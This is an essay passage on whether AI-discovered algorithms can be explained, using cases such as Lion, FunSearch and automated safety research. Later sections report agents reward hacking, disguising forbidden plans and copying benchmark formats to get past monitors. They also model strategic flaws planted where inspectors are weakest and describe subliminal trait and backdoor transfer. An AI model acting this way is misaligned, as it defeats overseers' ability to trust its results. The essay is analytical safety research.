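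## Does the kind of designer decide whether a design can be explained?

Whether people can explain a design depends mainly on its form and on what they can test, and much less on the kind of designer. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which several designers produced the same kind of design.

### Nine methods for choosing the same settings

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods the same task of improving the training of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. They used the training script from Karpathy's autoresearch. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates, and people set the range for each.

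Every method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, and each trial trained the model for five minutes. Ferreira and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and the script's original settings gave about 0.991.

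The four classical methods were random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. TPE estimates where good and bad settings lie and proposes more of the good kind. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes after each result. SMAC predicts the scores of untried settings from the results of settings already tried. Four other methods relied on a language model, and a hybrid called Centaur let a language model override some of CMA-ES's proposals.

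| Method | Mean best loss (standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9873 (0.0021) | 56% |
| TPE | 0.9768 (0.0019) | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 (0.0036) | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 (0.0002) | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code freely | 0.9770 (0.0027) | 5% |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 (0.0012) | 17% |

TPE and the code-editing Claude agent are too close to rank because their results differ by 0.0002 and vary ten times as much between seeds. Qwen, a smaller open model, barely improved on the original settings when it could change only the 14 hyperparameters. Ferreira and colleagues did not test Claude under that restriction.

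As with the six settings of the image classifier, the 14 settings are equally readable and equally unexplained whether TPE or Qwen chose them.

In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and attention over a long stretch of text in every layer. The language model in Centaur changed the batch size to 64, switched every layer to short stretches, and raised one of the learning rates. The result was the best of that run so far. Ferreira and colleagues explain that powers of two suit the hardware and that attention over short stretches saves memory.

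Both reasons are untested, because Centaur trained the language model's version but not the one it replaced. Across that run, the language model made 32 per cent of the proposals and 25 per cent of the improvements, so its proposals were slightly less likely than CMA-ES's to improve on the best result so far.

Claude's designs took a different form because it could rewrite the whole script. In its prompt, Claude was told that a small gain from deleting code was better than a large gain from adding complexity, and was asked for one line on what it had changed and why. The prompt for choosing the 14 settings contained no request for an explanation. People can therefore have at least some influence on how readable a language model's designs are without understanding how the model produces them.

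### Short programs

An evolutionary search can produce designs in very different forms. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. On simple image tasks it rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. The researchers could recognise these methods because the evolved programs were only a few dozen lines long.

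A later search discovered Lion, an optimizer that is better known because people have used it to train large models. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, into a change in the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for optimizers written as short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They searched over programs partly because people find them easier to analyse than neural networks.

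Each search started from AdamW, a standard optimizer, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and tested about a tenth of them on small training tasks. A random search of two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

By the end of a search, about 70 per cent of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. Software could identify and remove these automatically. In the winning program, the main calculation that remained was:

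$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m$$

Here *g* is the gradient, after two small adjustments, and *v* is a running average of earlier gradients. The second expression divides a number by its own size, which leaves only its sign, plus or minus one. Substituting the first equation into the third gives

$$v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$$

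so the odd-looking constants −0.109 and 1.109 only describe another running average.

The whole rule is now to average the recent gradients and move every weight by the same amount in the direction the average indicates. The published version of Lion rounds the constants to 0.9 and 0.99, keeps weight decay, and leaves out the two adjustments to the gradient. It also leaves out a hyperbolic cosine that the evolved program calculated at every step but never used.

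*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable, and it is in the sense that anyone can follow what its update rule does. But the rule doesn't explain why moving every weight by the same amount should train a large network well, when AdamW adjusts the amount for each weight.

FunSearch, a code evolution system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, also produces short programs, but a language model proposes them. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, on a grid with three positions in each dimension. FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

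The researchers also read a program that FunSearch had written for a related problem and noticed a symmetry in the sets it built. When they limited the search to sets with that symmetry, they found larger sets. They learned something about the problem by reading the program, even though they could not see how the language model had produced the program.

The kind of designer affects how hard a program is to read. An evolutionary search leaves useless statements and strange constants, whereas a language model tends to use familiar functions and meaningful variable names. But software removed most of the clutter from Lion, and good variable names do not explain why a program works.

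### Proof without explanation

Some results need no explanation for people to be certain that they are correct. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices is a table of coefficients. It forms 48 products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and then combines the products into the answer. The method is correct if and only if

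$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,w_{kr} = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k \text{ from 1 to 16}$$

The *u* and *v* are the weights for the entries of the two matrices, and the *w* are the weights for combining the products. *T* is 1 where the product of entry *i* of the first matrix and entry *j* of the second belongs in entry *k* of the answer, and 0 elsewhere. This gives 4,096 equations in 2,304 coefficients, which a computer can check almost instantly.

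Passing this check proves that the method works for every pair of complex matrices, apart from rounding errors, so there is no need to fear an unforeseen failure. But the coefficients do not show why 48 multiplications are enough, or whether 47 would be. The previous method is much easier to understand. It applies Volker Strassen's 1969 trick for 2 × 2 matrices twice and needs 49 multiplications.

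FunSearch's cap set is also easy to verify. Any two points on the grid determine exactly one third point that would complete a line, so a computer needs to check only the 130,816 pairs. But nobody can verify a training recipe this way, because no set of equations defines a good one. People can only try it on a sample of tasks, so they need to know why it works to predict what it will do on other tasks.

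### Explanations written by another program

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *ResearchEVO* that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and similar systems "discover without explaining", because they deliver code with no account of why it works. Zhao and colleagues built a rival system, which evolves an algorithm and then writes a scientific paper explaining it. They are right that the earlier systems don't explain their code, but the researchers who used FunSearch did study its programs and learn from them.

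ResearchEVO's own explanations are weaker than they look. In one case, it evolved a rule for correcting errors in a quantum computer. The rule multiplies certain weights by 1.5 for errors at the edge of the device, by 1.2 or 1.3 in two other situations, and by 1.0 for errors in the interior. Only three of the four factors have any effect, since multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing. With this rule, the average error rate fell from 0.257 to 0.254.

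The system then searched the literature and wrote a physical reason for each factor, for instance that components at the edge are noisier. The reasons may well be correct, but Zhao and colleagues describe this stage as "post-hoc rationalization" and report no experiment that tests the reasons. They also say that the search had no knowledge of quantum physics, but GPT-4o, the language model that proposed the programs, was surely trained on text about the subject.

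The generated paper also seems to misreport how the system found the factors. It says they came from varying each constant on a validation set, but Zhao and colleagues say the evolutionary search produced them.

### An update rule inside a neural network

Some automatically discovered algorithms are neither programs nor tables. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and an update rule determines how it changes in response to its experience. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on DiscoRL, a system that discovers such rules.

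In DiscoRL, the update rule is a neural network. It receives the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers trained many agents with the rule on 57 Atari games and used gradient descent to adjust the rule's weights so that the agents would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat the best rules designed by people on those games and also did well on games that were not used to discover it.

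People know this process about as well as any other training procedure, yet they cannot write down the resulting rule in a few lines. The design consists of weights, so the usual distinction between a design and its weights does not apply. Oh and colleagues could study the rule only by experiment. They found, for example, that some of the agent's predictions change shortly before a large reward. This is a partial explanation, like the one researchers reached for Thompson's circuit.

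A learning rule is easier to optimize as a neural network than as a short program, because the network's weights can improve by many small steps. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* leaves direct searches for short programs out of its experiments because they take too much compute. A single run of the search that found Lion tested about 30,000 programs, and testing a reinforcement-learning rule usually requires a compute-heavy simulation. Engineers who want a readable rule may therefore need a longer search.

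Chen, Liang and colleagues point out that neural optimizers are usually trained on small tasks and tend to work poorly on much larger ones. Their own programs had a similar problem. On larger tasks, performance eventually began to decline while the search score was still rising. A short program can overfit too, but people can read it and form an idea of why.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

An April 2026 study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, prompted Anthropic's warning of an "alien science". In it, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. This problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic published methods from the study, so outsiders can judge how much reading them helps.

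The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student one with four billion. In the main task, they had to decide which of two chat replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70 per cent then has a PGR of 0.5.

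Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

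The researchers then applied two of the methods to the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematical and programming problems were correct. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, produced no significant improvement. Anthropic writes in its summary that the trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it used EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 on the original task was not the highest. Either way, the trial tested only one method, applied in one simple way. Anthropic suggests letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026)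 describes agents that worked on several safety benchmarks at once.

Some agents also engaged in reward hacking. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to always choose it. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest, or changed one prediction at a time to deduce the correct answer from the change in score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

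### What reading the methods would have predicted

Wen and colleagues published five of the methods as short pseudocode. They found most of these simple and intuitive, and understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have. Someone who had read the methods carefully might have predicted some of the failures.

The second-best method relies heavily on the predictions the strong model makes before any training. Wen and colleagues note that these predictions were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. A reader who knew this could have guessed that the method would do badly on code.

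EM posterior also uses the strong model's prior beliefs, and a small calculation shows when it can help. Suppose the teacher says that reply A is better, and the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time. If the strong model initially gives A a 10 per cent chance of being better, Bayes' rule combines the two opinions:

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21$$

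The method now favours reply B, overruling the teacher. But if the strong model initially gives both replies an equal chance, the result is 0.7, and the method keeps the teacher's label. In this simplified version, the method can overrule the teacher only if the strong model initially gives the teacher's choice less than a 30 per cent chance.

On the data for Claude Sonnet 4, the model's initial preferences turned out to be too weak to correct many labels. Nobody could have learned that from the pseudocode, but it does show that these preferences needed to be measured before the trial. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preferences would have helped.

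Reading the pseudocode is less useful for predicting how large an effect will be. A reader could not tell from it that the PGR would be 0.78 rather than 0.4. Wen and colleagues describe one method, Overlap Density, as "alien". It keeps the half of the training examples that score best on four measures, such as whether similar examples have the same label. Each measure is easy to understand, but it is hard to say why the combination worked as well as it did.

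Reading the methods would have immediately exposed two of the hacks. If a method has the student pick the most common answer, the student is obviously not learning from a teacher. Further testing might not have caught these two hacks, because they also worked on the separate test data that Wen and colleagues prepared. For the other hacks, the final method may look normal, so an engineer would also need the record of what the agents submitted to the scoring server.

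### Taking a design apart

When reading a design is not enough to explain it, engineers can use ablation, removing or replacing parts of the design and measuring the effect. This requires the design and a way to test it, but not the designer.

Removing one part at a time can mislead when two parts do the same job, as in Birch's example of the traveller with two obstacles. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a possible case. The optimizer Adam keeps running averages that start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so it adjusts them with a formula called bias correction. The evolved optimizer turned bias correction off but used warm-up, starting with a low learning rate. The paper suggests that bias correction and warm-up may do the same job.

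In an invented example, an engineer trains a network with each combination and records its accuracy.

| | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| **With bias correction** | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| **Without bias correction** | 89.9% | 84.0% |

When a design has both warm-up and bias correction, removing only warm-up lowers its score by 0.2 points, and removing only bias correction lowers it by 0.1. Removing both lowers it by 6 points, so someone who tested only the single removals might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

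One way to divide the credit is to average each part's effect over the two orders in which she could add them. Warm-up adds 5.9 points if added first and 0.2 if added second, an average of 3.05. Bias correction adds 5.8 points if added first and 0.1 if added second, an average of 2.95. These averages, called Shapley values after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, sum to the full 6 points.

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. Trying the original and winning values of Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings in every combination would take 2^14 = 16,384 training runs, or 57 days on one graphics processor at five minutes per run. Testing the full winning design and then undoing its changes only one or two at a time takes 106 runs, or about nine hours, though it can miss effects that involve three or more settings. The engineer would also have to repeat the runs with new seeds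 to be sure that small differences were not due to chance.

Researchers can ablate the search as well as the design. When Ferreira and colleagues let a mid-sized language model make 80 per cent of Centaur's proposals, the loss was 0.9902, worse than the 0.9785 of CMA-ES alone. When the model made 10 to 50 per cent of the proposals, the loss was between 0.9746 and 0.9763. These results suggest how best to divide the work between the language model and CMA-ES, but they don't explain why the winning settings work.

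### From one design to a class of problems

An ablation on one task shows which parts matter on that task. Explainable benchmarking, which van Stein and colleagues recommend, extends this analysis to many versions of an algorithm and many problems.

1. Run a large number of variants of the algorithm on a varied set of test problems.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts performance from the variant's parts and settings and the properties of the problem.
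3. Analyse this model to find out which parts matter most, and on which kinds of problem.

A tool called IOHxplainer does this for optimisation algorithms. It can show, for example, when combining two earlier solutions into a new one helps. The "no free lunch" theorems prove that no optimisation algorithm is better than the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can be better only on certain kinds of problem, so an explanation of its success has to include the properties of those problems.

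The statistical model in step 2 of this method may itself be hard to understand, and attributing performance to a part does not explain how that part works. Van Stein and colleagues also distinguish explaining known results from predicting new ones. They think current methods cannot make reliable predictions for unseen algorithms and unseen problems. Someone who fears a design will fail under new conditions would need such predictions.

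### A theory for Lion

People can sometimes find a mathematical explanation later, as they did for Lion. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues started from the observation that Lion worked well but did not belong to any family of optimizers with a theoretical basis. They published their theory in the same year that Lion was published.

The key is the combination of the sign with weight decay. At each step, Lion changes a weight *x* as follows, where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and *u* the average of recent gradients:

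$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta\,(\text{sign}(u) + \lambda x)$$

The sign is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. If *x* is greater than 1/λ, then λ*x* is greater than 1 and the expression in brackets is positive whatever the gradient is. The weight must therefore shrink. The same holds in reverse for weights below −1/λ. For any reasonably small learning rate,

$$|x_{\text{new}}| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \le (1 - \eta\lambda)\left(|x| - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

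so any excess over 1/λ shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. The evolved program had a λ of about 0.46, which keeps every weight between roughly −2.2 and 2.2 in the long run.

*Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization*, a poster by Chen, Liu and colleagues about the same work, reports that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight no larger than 1/λ in size. Engineers had thought of weight decay as a gentle pull towards zero, but in Lion it sets this limit on the size of the weights.

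Proving that Lion approaches this minimum is harder, because the loss can rise for a while along the way. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the process runs. Similarly, a ball rolling over hilly ground with friction goes up and down, but its total energy, from height and motion together, only falls, so the ball must eventually come to rest. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) presents such a function for a family of optimizers related to Lion, in the limit of very small steps.

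That family includes Muon, which human researchers designed. *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon follows the same general rule with a different function in place of the sign, and that its weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. The same theory therefore covers an optimizer found by evolutionary search and one designed by people, without relying on how either was discovered.

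The theory is an incomplete mechanism explanation because it identifies the problem that Lion solves but not why solving it produces better networks. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that Lion's advantage over AdamW grows with the batch size and is not statistically significant on some large language datasets. The limit of 1/λ is the same for every batch size, so it cannot by itself explain why the advantage grows.

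### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede gives a general reason to worry less about opaque designers. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. An idea that comes from a dream or a lucky guess can still be true. Duede argues that the same applies to ideas from neural networks, so long as scientists can justify them in some other way.

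In one of his examples, from mathematics, researchers trained a neural network to predict one property of knots from several others, and looked at which of those properties influenced its predictions. This led them to a conjecture, which they refined and proved. Nobody has to trust or understand the network to accept the theorem, because the proof does not depend on it.

AlphaEvolve's coefficients fit this argument because the 4,096 equations justify them, however they were found. The theorem about Lion's limit on the weights is similar. The claim that Lion trains large models well rests instead on experiments, but people can run those experiments without knowing which mutations led to Lion.

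The argument is harder to apply when discovery and justification use the same test. TPE uses validation loss to find its settings, and that same loss is the evidence that the settings are good. In Anthropic's study, some agents used the scoring server to extract the correct answers, so their scores were not evidence that their methods worked. Duede's argument requires independent justification, and the study's closest approximations were the new tasks and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4. The best method passed on both new tasks, though much less convincingly on code, while EM posterior showed no clear benefit on the larger model.

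DiscoRL's network is itself the discovery, and it has to keep working every time someone trains an agent with it. The network in the knot example, by contrast, suggested an idea, and the argument that followed didn't depend on the network. DiscoRL's results on new games give people some reason to rely on it for similar games. But those results don't show how different a task has to be before the rule stops working, and there is no short program or theorem from which anyone could work this out.

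## When does the designer matter even if the design can be read?

People who can justify a design independently don't need to care where it came from. But often they have tested it on only a few tasks and understand only part of it, so their justification is incomplete. Their knowledge of the designer then becomes part of their evidence for the design.

### Judging work by its origin

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes two ways to evaluate a piece of work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. In his example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its derivations or find out how competent and careful the professors who wrote it are. Most real evaluations combine the two.

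Carlsmith argues that process-focused evaluation matters more as output-focused evaluation gets weaker. He is writing about AI systems that do alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the argument also applies to designs. If an engineer can test a training recipe only on small models, evidence that its designer was careful and honest should make her more confident in it.

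Researchers already rely on this kind of evidence when they review each other's work. They usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to do good research, not to flatter or cheat them. Carlsmith points out that they may not have such evidence about an AI system. A review thorough enough for a colleague's paper may therefore not be thorough enough for the same paper from an AI system.

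He suggests that process evidence about AI systems can come from experiments on how they behave in many situations and from methods for examining their internal workings. Both help predict whether a system that works well where people can check it will also work well where they can't. Process opacity makes it harder to trust a designer, but not impossible, because an engineer could have good evidence of this kind without knowing why a language model proposed a dropout rate of 0.07.

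Carlsmith also compares fields by how easily people can evaluate the work. Evaluation is easiest where a single number measures success, harder in ordinary experimental science, and hardest in fields such as philosophy, where people can only think and argue. Much of AI design belongs to the easiest group because a recipe has a validation score. But that score measures only what the evaluator tests, and no benchmark measures whether a designer has hidden something.

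### Blind and strategic errors

A random or evolutionary search makes blind errors, which follow from its rule and its evaluator. For example, it may favour fast learners or lucky candidates. A strategic error is one that a designer chooses because it will pass inspection.

The difference affects how much a successful inspection proves. Suppose that flaws come in several kinds, that kind *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a blind search's flaws, and that inspectors catch it with probability *c*ᵢ. The share of flaws that they miss is then

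$$\sum_i p_i(1 - c_i)$$

A designer who knows the inspectors' weaknesses can choose the kind of flaw they are worst at catching, which gets through with probability 1 − min *c*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the probability that they catch a flaw of kind *i*.

In an invented example, there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and inspectors catch 99 per cent of the first nine kinds but only 10 per cent of the tenth. They miss about 10 per cent of the flaws that a blind search produces, but 90 per cent of those planted by a strategic designer, who uses only the tenth kind. A company that had tested its inspectors on ordinary mistakes would expect them to miss only about 10 per cent.

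Language models make blind errors too, and probably far more often than strategic ones. But a model may have learned from its training text how people review code, and its prompt may list the rules that reviewers enforce. It could therefore exploit a weakness in the inspection on its first attempt. Even without a long-term plan, an agent that pursues only a higher score has a reason to hide a forbidden shortcut.

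### Ten safety problems

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents work in parallel on one problem. Each reads the survey and the results so far, chooses an idea and describes it in a short paper before any training.
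3. A monitor, which is also a language model, checks the code for forbidden steps, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The approved code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents any test examples. It also rejects methods that clearly harm the model's general abilities.
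6. The agents share the result and return to step 2, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when one result is weak. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

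| Problem | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of larger test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it otherwise treats as false | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
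| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2 times |
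| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% | 2 times |

These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of typically about 150 noisy scores. But the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to the larger models in the table. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the test conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke it.

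In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples, which came from simple templates and public data.

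Anthropic overstates the result in its summary when it writes that the agents found fixes for all ten problems "without degrading capabilities". In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that the target model became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and that in five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods still passed the check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A larger test would help to fix this weakness in output-focused evaluation, whoever had designed the methods.

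### Familiar methods and concealed shortcuts

Most of the agents' methods relied on known techniques rather than an "alien science". On sycophancy, 98 per cent of them used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' methods scored higher than the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, but the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

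The evidence of cheating came from the process. After each run, a language model read the agents' transcripts in pieces, including their chains of thought, and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the full transcript. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent.

- In 26, the agent submitted the same model again in the hope of a luckier score.
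- In 10, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor.
- In 8, the agent disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it.

Nobody could detect the 26 repeated submissions by reading the method, because nothing was wrong with it. They were detectable because the same model appeared twice in the run record. One agent called the practice "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A random search benefits from luck in the same way, so these cases are mostly familiar.

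Between 13 and 18 attempts, or about 1 per cent of all transcripts, involved copying a benchmark's format or disguising a plan. In one, an agent wrote that putting a wrong belief into a question was exactly what a sycophancy benchmark did, but that it could defend this as a generic pattern if it varied the wording enough. Someone who read only the finished training data would have seen varied questions containing wrong beliefs, which is a sensible way to train a model against sycophancy. The agent's reasoning showed that it had chosen the variety partly to get the data past review, which is a small strategic error.

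None of the 39 attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Only one reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but adds that this "might not be true for future models". Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They warn that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

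The 39 transcripts that contain a plan to cheat are fairly good evidence that some agents cheated, because an agent has little reason to write out such a plan if it isn't considering it. The other 1,562 transcripts are weaker evidence that the rest did not cheat, because an agent's stated reasons may not faithfully reflect its reasoning, and it may have a plan that it doesn't write down.

### A preference hidden in numbers

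A patient reviewer might notice that training data resemble a benchmark. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is harder to detect because the data seem unrelated to what the model learns from them. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026).

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
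2. Ask it to continue many short lists of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names owls. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

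The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student learns. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all of their weights, and 87 per cent of the time when it could change them only through a very small adapter, a set of added weights that allows only simple changes. These figures come from the learning rates that produced the strongest effect, so 87 per cent is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

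*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA adapters. Later results count against this. Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens the effect, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it in a small model without an adapter. Engineers therefore cannot assume that training all the weights will protect them from it.

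### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proposed a theory based on the starting weights that the teacher and student share. The main idea fits into a few lines for a teacher that acquired its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs on the training prompts differ from the teacher's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, one small step with learning rate η changes its weights by δ = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. It follows that

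$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. The step points at least partly towards that change whenever the change affects the teacher's outputs on the training prompts, even if the prompts contain only numbers. The argument no longer works if the student starts from a different base model, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

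The theory doesn't predict how strongly the student will show the trait, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been given an instruction, because the teacher's weights haven't changed. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and training moves the student's activations in a similar direction.

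Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The results below are for small models from the Pythia family.

| What teacher and student share | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among these students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
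| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. The student's preference for the teacher's animal fell in four of six tests and never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points.

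Student models can acquire skills and hidden behaviours as well as a preference for a particular animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after it learned from unrelated data. It also reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, can transfer to students.

An evaluator can even pass a trait to the model it scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from a language model judge, and the trained model acquired the judge's trait. They detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. In automated design, the evaluator may also be a language model, so an engineer could read every score in the run record without seeing that the scores carried a preference.

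### What the origin of the data reveals

An engineer can understand every step of a recipe for training her model on a given set of 25,800 lists of numbers and still not know that the model will come to prefer cats. It would warn her to know that a copy of the same base model wrote the lists after being told to love cats.

In the substitution test, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same lists as the teacher, the student would learn the same preference. The preference comes from the data, so changing the designer while keeping the data the same would not remove the worry. But a biased teacher routinely produces such lists, and a random number generator almost never would. Knowing that the lists came from a biased teacher is therefore evidence that they can pass on the preference, even though people cannot see this in the lists.

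The teacher could influence the student without choosing numbers for that purpose. It received an instruction about cats and a request for numbers, and its preference slightly affected which numbers it wrote. Strictly speaking, this is a blind error. A language model could pass on a trait without any hidden purpose, which makes it easier to understand Anthropic's fear that misalignment could build up over several generations of models.

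The danger also depends on how much room a design has for such traces. Six settings with 100 possible values each can hold about 40 bits, and an engineer can retrain with each setting changed. A design with 25,800 lists of ten three-digit numbers can hold about 2.6 million bits, and an engineer cannot test the effect of every number.

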